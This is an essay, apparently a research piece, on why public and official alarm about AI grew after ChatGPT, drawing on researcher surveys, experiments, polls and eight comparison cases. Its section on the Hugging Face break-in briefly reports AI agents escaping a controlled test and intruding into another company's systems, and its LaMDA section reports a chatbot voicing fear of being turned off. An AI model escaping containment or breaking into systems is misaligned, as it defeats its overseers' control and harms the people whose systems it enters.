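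Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and had been a prominent skeptic, described his own alarm in a podcast that summer. He listed Deep Blue's victory at chess, the Go programs, machine translation and finally the systems that answer questions and write poetry. He was upset that computers were reaching goals he had thought unreachable, and doing so faster and faster.

None of the three blamed ChatGPT alone. All three cited the pace of progress, which supports the first mechanism, at least among people who had followed the field for decades. AlphaGo is on Hofstadter's list, so it may have contributed to a worry he expressed only seven years later.

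These are recollections, though, and people often don't know what changed their minds. What convinced Hinton may also differ from what led him to speak out. PaLM had existed for a year before he left Google, and he said that at 75 he was ready to retire anyway.

### What other AI researchers thought

Hinton and Bengio are only two people, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian publication Portfolio, reports the results.

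| Survey | Respondents | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The forecasts shifted most, by 13 years, in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. Before then they had barely moved, and some researchers became more relaxed after AlphaGo. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

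The forecast dates are rather uncertain. When Grace's team asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, instead of every task, the 2023 answer was 2116, and nobody knows why the two answers are so far apart. But the occupation forecast had also moved earlier, by 48 years, so the change doesn't depend on one wording. It doesn't seem to come from a reassessment of particular skills either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compared forecasts for 32 specific tasks and found that they had moved earlier by only one year on average, and that 11 of them had moved later. Researchers apparently came away from 2023 with a general sense that AI was progressing quickly.

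Machine-learning researchers were not noticeably more worried after spring 2023 than before it. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. The mean probability they gave that machines able to do every task would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity fell from 14% to 9%. The median answer on extremely bad outcomes had also been 5% in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

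By October 2023, after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, the typical AI researcher expected powerful machines much sooner but considered them no more dangerous than before. Of those who answered a question about other people's fears, 55% attributed concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. If the warnings worked as opinion cues, they don't seem to have swayed the signers' own colleagues.

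The median risk estimate rose to 10% by December 2024, but the mean rose much less, to 18.3%. People presumably tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few change their answer. Researchers also remained split on whether to slow down. In 2023, 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity and 38% favored faster progress. In 2024 each view had 34% support, although support for "much slower" progress had grown from 5% to 9%.

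Researchers' opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. It asked a different question from the earlier survey, so comparing the two results can't show how fast opinion changed. If opinion did change, the 2023 alarm spread to most researchers years after it appeared in the newspapers.

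### What a warning does to the people who hear it

The best evidence on whether warnings change opinions comes from experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to human existence, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

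The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving up one step. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. People still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, so extinction did not become their main worry.

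Explicit warnings therefore have some effect, as Hou and colleagues also found with their 97 readers, but reading a few headlines has little. Both studies took place well after 2023, among people who had probably heard such warnings already, so a first warning might have more effect. The effects of repeated warnings might add up, or each might wear off within a day.

Hoes and Gilardi tested different messages without attributing them to anyone, so their results don't show how much Hinton's reputation mattered. Research on public opinion suggests that it depended on what other experts were saying. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people tend to follow prominent figures when those figures agree and to divide when they don't. AI's leading researchers disagreed in 2023. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio,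 openly rejected their fears, so a newspaper reader that May could have found a famous scientist on either side.

Polls taken around the most dramatic warnings show very little change in public opinion, though a strong effect should have been visible. In Rethink Priorities' polls, worry about AI in daily life rose only slightly between April and June 2023, when Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared, and Dutch opinion of ChatGPT improved a little. The warnings could still explain part of the rise in American concern, since nobody measured it month by month. There is much better evidence that they influenced officials, some of whom quoted them, than that they influenced the wider public.

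Outside an experiment, it is also hard to tell whether a warning frightened its audience or attracted people who were already frightened. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before it began, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. (The question at Harvard asked about "unimpeded" progress, which may have raised the answers.)

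### Whether anyone would have listened without ChatGPT

In January 2023, before any of these warnings and before GPT-4's official release, Monmouth's poll already found more fear of extinction than in 2015. But prominent people had kept up their warnings between the two polls, and those may explain some of the increase. In 2017, for example, Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization.

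A more serious objection is that the public might have ignored the warnings of 2023 if ChatGPT hadn't already made people curious about AI. Earlier warnings, in 2014 and 2015, hadn't caused lasting public alarm in the West.

The history of one statistic supports this objection. AI Impacts published its 2022 survey results in August, nearly four months before ChatGPT came out. On 24 March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors opened a New York Times essay with a statistic from the survey. They wrote that half of more than 700 researchers had put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or more. The statistic could now alarm a very large audience, although it had been public for seven months.

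(It was also misleading. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 of them answered that particular question, which was about people losing control of AI. The median was 5% on the more general question.)

Still, warnings could attract attention before ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The survey presumably drew attention partly because it gave dates for machines taking people's jobs, but its reception suggests that journalists would have reported a dramatic finding about AI even without a chatbot to try.

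The objection is probably right about the size of the audience, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT caused the warnings. Hinton's reasons included a model the public had never used, and the pause letter set its limit at GPT-4. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 without releasing ChatGPT first, some of the same people would surely have spoken up, though we can't know how many newspapers would have put their warnings on the front page.

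### Who stood to gain from the fear

The day after the extinction statement appeared, an AI researcher argued in The Conversation that fear commercially benefited the companies that signed it. At the Senate hearing, Altman had proposed that the government license the development of powerful AI. A large company can afford to meet the conditions of a license, but a small competitor or a group of volunteers might not. The article quoted Emad Mostaque, the head of a smaller AI company, who called licenses "kinda moat", meaning a barrier that protects a business from its rivals.

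The same writer saw nothing in the technology to justify the panic. GPT-3 had many of ChatGPT's abilities in 2020, and he and others had written papers about its strengths and weaknesses while "the world carried on as always". In his account, the change in March was mostly talk. Microsoft researchers claimed to have found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and the pause letter came out the day they submitted their paper. He thought scientists had proved as open to groupthink as anybody else.

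The companies did have a commercial motive, but it doesn't apply to many of the people who gave the warnings. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had just left Google. The companies also disagreed about what they wanted, since Meta, one of the largest, took no part in the extinction statement. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, said his former colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". One former employee can't speak for the whole industry, but he no longer had a product to promote.

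The sincerity of a warning has little bearing on whether it alarmed people. A warning from Altman would sway someone who believed him just as much if he gave it with OpenAI's market share in mind. His motives matter if the public or officials suspected them, because they would then have discounted what he said.

Other critics objected that fear of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be for people to safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show that governments can do so without neglecting something else.

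The experiments provide evidence against part of this criticism. People who read about extinction did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in one of the three studies they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, points out that this finding concerns individuals. It does not show whether the warnings changed what governments regulate or which research gets funded. People can worry about several risks at once more easily than a summit can address them all, and the Bletchley summit concentrated on the most advanced models.

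## Other releases and incidents that test the explanations

ChatGPT had so many new features at once that comparing it with AlphaGo and GPT-3 can't show which one mattered. Eight other cases, five before ChatGPT and three after it, had only some of those features. The last column of the table shortens the four explanations to "ability", "access", "speed" and "warnings".

| Case | Who could use it | What it could do | Spread | Documented reaction | Bearing on the explanations |
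|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon on GPT-3, July 2020 | Anyone who paid, after a free week | Continue a story from whatever the player typed | A million players on the older version; number on GPT-3 unknown | Delight; later, anger at a content filter | Weakens access a little |
| LaMDA, June 2022 | Google staff | Hold a fluent conversation | None | Headlines about a sentient machine; ridicule from experts | Weakens the idea that an apparent mind is enough |
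| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Americans, free | Converse, with many errors | 70,000 conversations in days | Mockery and complaints about offensive replies | Weakens access alone; supports ability |
| Image generators, 2022 | Almost anyone by autumn, free or cheaply | Make a picture from a description | Over 1.5 million users of one of them by September | Protests by artists | Supports ability; weakens the need for conversation |
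| Galactica, November 2022 | Anyone, free | Write scientific text, often false | Offline within three days | Criticism from researchers | Tests very little |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Anyone, free | Solve hard problems in mathematics and code | Top of Apple's US app chart in a week | Alarm about markets, China and data | Weakens speed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organizations | Find and exploit software flaws | None among the public | Urgent meetings of officials and banks | For elites, supports ability and warnings and weakens access |
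| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not a product | Not a product | Not a product | Pressure from Congress; high concern in polls | Supports warnings, weakly |

Four of the first five cases (LaMDA, BlenderBot 3, the image generators and Galactica) fell between Pew's polls of November 2021 and December 2022. Americans' concern about AI hardly changed between those polls, so these cases can't have had much lasting effect on the general public, though they may have upset particular groups.

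### Talking to a machine before ChatGPT

AI Dungeon is an online adventure game in which the player types anything and a language model writes what happens next. The startup Latitude launched it in late 2019 on GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Bicknell reports in *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* that 100,000 people played it in the first week, and that six weeks later it had more than a million players. In July 2020 Latitude added a version based on GPT-3, which it called the most dramatic improvement since the launch. This version let ordinary people use GPT-3 without applying to OpenAI.

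Nick Walton, the creator of AI Dungeon, said that players could tell very clearly when Latitude had switched them to GPT-3, and that many offered to pay for it, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). The price was $10 a month.

One player, Kaj Sotala, did call the results "scary" in *GPT-3 space opera* (2020). He had already seen other people's games, but found it quite different to type in random things himself and get a fitting reply much of the time. The access view predicts this reaction. But Sotala had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so he was hardly a typical player.

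Anyone who typed an essay question into the game would also have underestimated GPT-3. In August 2020 Walton (2020) warned people not to judge GPT-3 by the game. The first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, which stopped people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API, and Latitude had trained its version of GPT-3 further for storytelling.

The community that had rallied around the game eventually turned on Latitude, Bicknell reports, after the company introduced a filter in April 2021 to block material related to child sexual abuse. Players objected to the company's control of the model rather than to the model itself. The game setting may also have kept people calm, since a false statement in a story does no harm and a silly one can be funny. The game's million players are therefore weaker evidence about ChatGPT than they seem.

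BlenderBot 3 is a better comparison, because its launch was about as close as anyone came to testing what would have happened if OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to everyone as a chatbot. Meta put it on a public website on 5 August 2022, and Americans could chat with it for free. It had 175 billion parameters, the same number as the largest GPT-3.

People made fun of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022) reports that BlenderBot told CNN it was alive and human, watched anime and had an Asian wife. It also claimed that Donald Trump was still president. *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) describes occasional antisemitic replies. The coverage treated the chatbot's claim to be alive as one more embarrassment for Meta, though it might have frightened people.

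Meta had promised little in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), calling the chatbot "certainly not at a human level" and admitting that it was sometimes incorrect, inconsistent and off-topic. A few days after the launch, Meta defended public demonstrations as necessary for improving such systems. A quarter of the participants had given feedback, on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, and had flagged only 0.11% of those messages, fewer than 300, as inappropriate. The replies in the news were therefore unusual, unless most users didn't bother to report similar ones.

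By then Meta had collected 70,000 conversations with BlenderBot. Even if each one came from a different person, ChatGPT attracted more than ten times as many people in its first five days. BlenderBot was free and conversational, so those features can't have been enough to make a chatbot spread, let alone cause alarm. A chatbot also had to give useful answers. This supports the version of the ability view that stresses what an ordinary person could get from a plain request.

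BlenderBot may also have failed because many people already distrusted Meta and because the chatbot wasn't available worldwide. ChatGPT invented facts too, but reporters were kinder to it, probably because its good answers were much better.

### A chatbot that one engineer thought was a person

Hardly anyone outside Google could use LaMDA, the company's language model built for conversation, but in June 2022 people around the world read that it might be alive. The claim came from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, whose story the Washington Post published on 11 June in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022).

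Lemoine had submitted transcripts of nine conversations to support his case. *LaMDA Comes Alive*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in one of them the chatbot described itself as a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality. He had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as Google's ethical violations. Google told the Post that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it.

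9to5Google reports that Google had announced an app that would let "small groups of people" test a newer version of LaMDA. So people could read Lemoine's transcripts, but they couldn't question LaMDA themselves.

Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, found that nearly all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, although some saw the affair as a sign of larger problems in the field. By the end of July, Google had dismissed him, and he was also complaining that the chatbot was racist and biased. Prater (2022), in *Google’s AI chatbot—sentient and similar to ‘a kid that happened to*, reports that Lemoine compared the chatbot to a kid who happened to know physics.

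General concern about AI hardly moved after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA was a person and was afraid to die. This counts against the idea that people become alarmed whenever a machine seems to have a mind, and it agrees with the experiments in which human-like wording had almost no effect on people's fears. But the case doesn't show how people would have felt if they had talked to LaMDA themselves, as Lemoine had.

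The LaMDA incident also supports one part of the explanation based on warnings. A single engineer gave this warning, his colleagues rejected it, and nobody else could check it. In 2023 the warnings came from many prominent researchers, and anybody could try a chatbot before forming an opinion. Readers with no opinion about machine consciousness had good reason to believe the experts in both years.

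### Artists and scientists object

Image generators caused alarm among artists in 2022. In April, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. It had more than 1.5 million users by 28 September, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list. The startup Midjourney opened its generator to the public in July, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. At the end of August, Jason Allen won a digital-art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using Midjourney, and many artists were furious.

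Artists feared for their income and objected that companies had trained these programs on their work without asking. By late November, their revolt was the first headline in *Artists Rebel Against AI, One Weird Trick Beats Go Model*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

Image generators such as Midjourney alarmed artists because the pictures were good enough to compete with the artists' own work, and because artists could easily check this. Their alarm supports both the ability view and the free access view. It also suggests that conversation isn't necessary for alarm, since the generators didn't hold conversations and people didn't suspect Midjourney of having feelings.

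The image generators also show how narrow alarm can be. An accountant could play with DALL-E 2 for an evening and see no threat to accountancy. Artists, like Go players after AlphaGo, were a small group with a great deal at stake while everyone else watched. ChatGPT may have differed because far more people write than draw, if not for a living then at school or work. Among these cases, the image generators are the best evidence for the argument from generality, since they had impressive ability, free access and fairly rapid growth but lacked breadth. They also lacked conversation, so this evidence can't fully separate the effects of the two.

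Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles, on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. Meta wanted it to help scientists summarize papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. Galactica alarmed researchers, and critics found that its output was biased and often false. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team paused the public demonstration on 17 November.

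The day before ChatGPT came out, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) called Galactica's output "alarmingly plausible nonsense" in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* discussed whether Galactica was dangerous. It was the opening letter in the newsletter issue that also covered the artists' revolt. Yann LeCun complained about the public's response. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* quotes an MIT Technology Review report that blamed the failure on Meta's hubris.

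Galactica was online for only three days, so it provides little evidence about the effect of free access. It does show that experts could raise an alarm about a language model before ChatGPT, and could do so because the model was unreliable. ChatGPT was unreliable too, but Meta had offered Galactica to scientists as a source of knowledge, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT to everyone as something to try out. OpenAI also left ChatGPT online. If Meta had left Galactica online, it might have found a wider audience, or people might have lost interest, as they did with BlenderBot.

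### DeepSeek and a second sudden success

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came closest to repeating ChatGPT's launch. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 did about as well as o1, OpenAI's best publicly available model at the time. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, and within a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

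The alarm was mainly about money and rivalry, and very little of it was about what a clever chatbot might do to its users or to humanity. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors thought AI companies might need fewer of its chips than expected. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison others had made about AlphaGo. Italy's data protection authority ordered the chatbot blocked, and several governments banned it from official devices, out of concern about how users' data was handled.

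There is also no sign of a lasting increase in public concern. Pew's figure that June was slightly lower than its figure for August 2023. Concern could have risen in February and fallen again before the poll, but that would be a much smaller effect than ChatGPT's.

R1 is therefore stronger evidence than Threads or Pokémon GO that rapid adoption alone doesn't cause public alarm, because the product was a chatbot. Someone who favors the speed explanation still has two replies. The first is that downloads don't create common knowledge. In a Caltech survey of registered voters, only 42% had heard of DeepSeek, while 74% had heard of OpenAI. This suggests that a chatbot can top the download charts without most people hearing of it.

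The other reply is that most people whom a free chatbot could frighten were already frightened, so by 2025 they saw R1 as just another chatbot, even if it was cheaper to train. This reply is quite convincing, but it makes the speed view hard to test with any later product.

### Officials alarmed by a model they couldn't use

In April 2026 a model that almost nobody could use caused the fastest official reaction of any AI system. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more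 than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest American banks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, told Fox News that there was "definitely a sense of urgency". By the end of the week the Bank of Canada had met that country's main lenders, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. (The American meeting was a little less dramatic than it sounds, since many of the executives were in town for another event.)

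The officials hadn't tried the model and were relying on what other people told them. A week later the Treasury was still asking for access, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months after the meeting. Warnings about the systems that move money between banks helped trigger Bessent's worry, according to Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026).

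This is elite alarm, and it led to action. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, as calling such discussions "extremely beneficial". In June the White House used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos model after a warning from Amazon, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). An official told Axios that any future model that capable would have to go through the government before release. Official alarm can also lead to support for AI, as when South Korea's government responded to AlphaGo by paying for more AI research.

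Anthropic's word alone probably wouldn't have convinced officials. The company was fighting the administration in court because the Pentagon had labeled it a risk to the military's supply chain, and officials had little reason to help it. But outsiders could check some of its claims. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and OpenBSD's maintainers could confirm it was real. Outsiders had no comparable way to check Lemoine's claim about LaMDA.

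The reaction to Mythos supports the view that elites respond to what a model can do, since officials reacted to a specific ability. It also supports the view that warnings matter, since the officials learned about that ability from others. It weakens the idea that people have to use a system themselves, or see the public adopt it, before they take it seriously.

It is much less clear whether Mythos alarmed the public. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, 50% of American adults said they weren't familiar with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. That is a poor measure of alarm, because someone can worry about a product without knowing who runs the company. In June, 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, compared with 68% in an earlier poll by the same firm, according to The Star's *Half of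 Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

But opinion was already getting worse before Mythos. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that in March 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. They were worried about jobs, education and data centers, and 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities. Mythos could have added to these worries without the effect showing in a poll about AI in general.

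### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved no new product for the public to try or adopt, so any increase in public alarm must have come from the news itself or what others said about it.

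Anthropic began looking for similar failures two days after the disclosure and found some of its own, the earliest from April. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had withheld information they had requested and wasn't treating the incidents seriously enough. They also doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

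*Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans raised anxieties about AI when they questioned Bessent in the House on 15 September. By then legislators were also thinking about Mythos, an election campaign and a new round of warnings. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", but later that month he met technology executives who signed a promise to police themselves.

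Several polls from that autumn found high concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. The poll also found that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*).

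The break-in can't have caused much of the latest increase, because it was already public by August, when the figure was 36%. A rise of three points could also be chance in samples of this size. The main events between the two polls were a series of warnings. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, a colleague of his put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Amodei called for slower AI development. In the later poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

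Support for a slowdown wasn't much higher than in 2023, though. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing. A Politico poll taken a few days earlier found 48% in favor of a pause and 31% against, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had found 51% in favor of pausing some AI research. The wording differs too much for exact comparisons, but the public still seems divided after three years of better models and an actual break-in.

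The incident may have changed what people are afraid of. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Without an earlier poll that used the same list, there's no way to tell how much of the fear of hacking came from the break-in, how much came from Mythos, and how much predated both.

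### Whether alarm needs access

Elites can become alarmed about an AI system that the public can't use, even if they haven't used it themselves. The Mythos meeting is the clearest example, and Geoffrey Hinton's reaction to PaLM is an older one. Elites do seem to need information they trust about what a system can do. Officials in 2026 got it from Anthropic, banks and software companies, and Hinton got it from working at Google.

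Public access can still affect elites indirectly. Legislators take up issues that voters care about, and in 2023 journalists could assume their readers had heard of ChatGPT. Far fewer officials might have taken an interest in the letter calling for a pause if their own children hadn't been using a chatbot for homework.

The evidence that public alarm depends on access to the system is mixed. AlphaGo alarmed South Koreans even though they couldn't use it, so access isn't strictly necessary, but the same live match had nothing like that effect in the United States. LaMDA made headlines worldwide without public access or a live event, and caused no lasting concern.

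Recent polls also weaken the suggestion in the 2023 figures that using AI calms people. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use had increased while opinion of AI had worsened. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that half of Americans surveyed in August 2026 were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users. The share who were angry about it had grown from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

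The age gap in concern about AI has also reversed, although the polls asked different questions. In 2023, adults under 30 were less likely than older people to be mostly concerned about AI. In the October 2026 poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. This supports the view that experience with AI can cause concern, though young people also have more to fear from a bad job market.

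### Few cases and a prepared audience

Eight cases are too few to support a general rule, especially as no two of them differ in only one respect. BlenderBot was weaker than ChatGPT and came from a company with a worse reputation. The image generators could neither hold a conversation nor write an essay. The records are also uneven. Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in 2026, while the reactions to AI Dungeon survive mostly in posts and interviews with people who liked it.

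Companies also decide who gets access based partly on how dangerous they think a system is. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its ability. The restriction may itself have alarmed officials, since a company would need a reason to refuse to sell its best product. Treating access and ability as separate causes is therefore risky in this case, even though almost nobody outside a few dozen organizations could use the model.

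The largest difficulty with the last three cases is that ChatGPT had already made their audience familiar with AI. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026). A banker who heard about Mythos had probably used a chatbot for years and watched it improve, while a banker in 2020 would have needed a long explanation of what a language model was before the warning made sense.

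No treasury secretary called a meeting about GPT-3, although OpenAI was worried enough to restrict it. Mythos was far more dangerous than GPT-3, which may be why officials reacted to it, but ChatGPT may also have made them more likely to believe such warnings. Both explanations are probably true, and no later case can separate their effects because every audience has now heard of ChatGPT.
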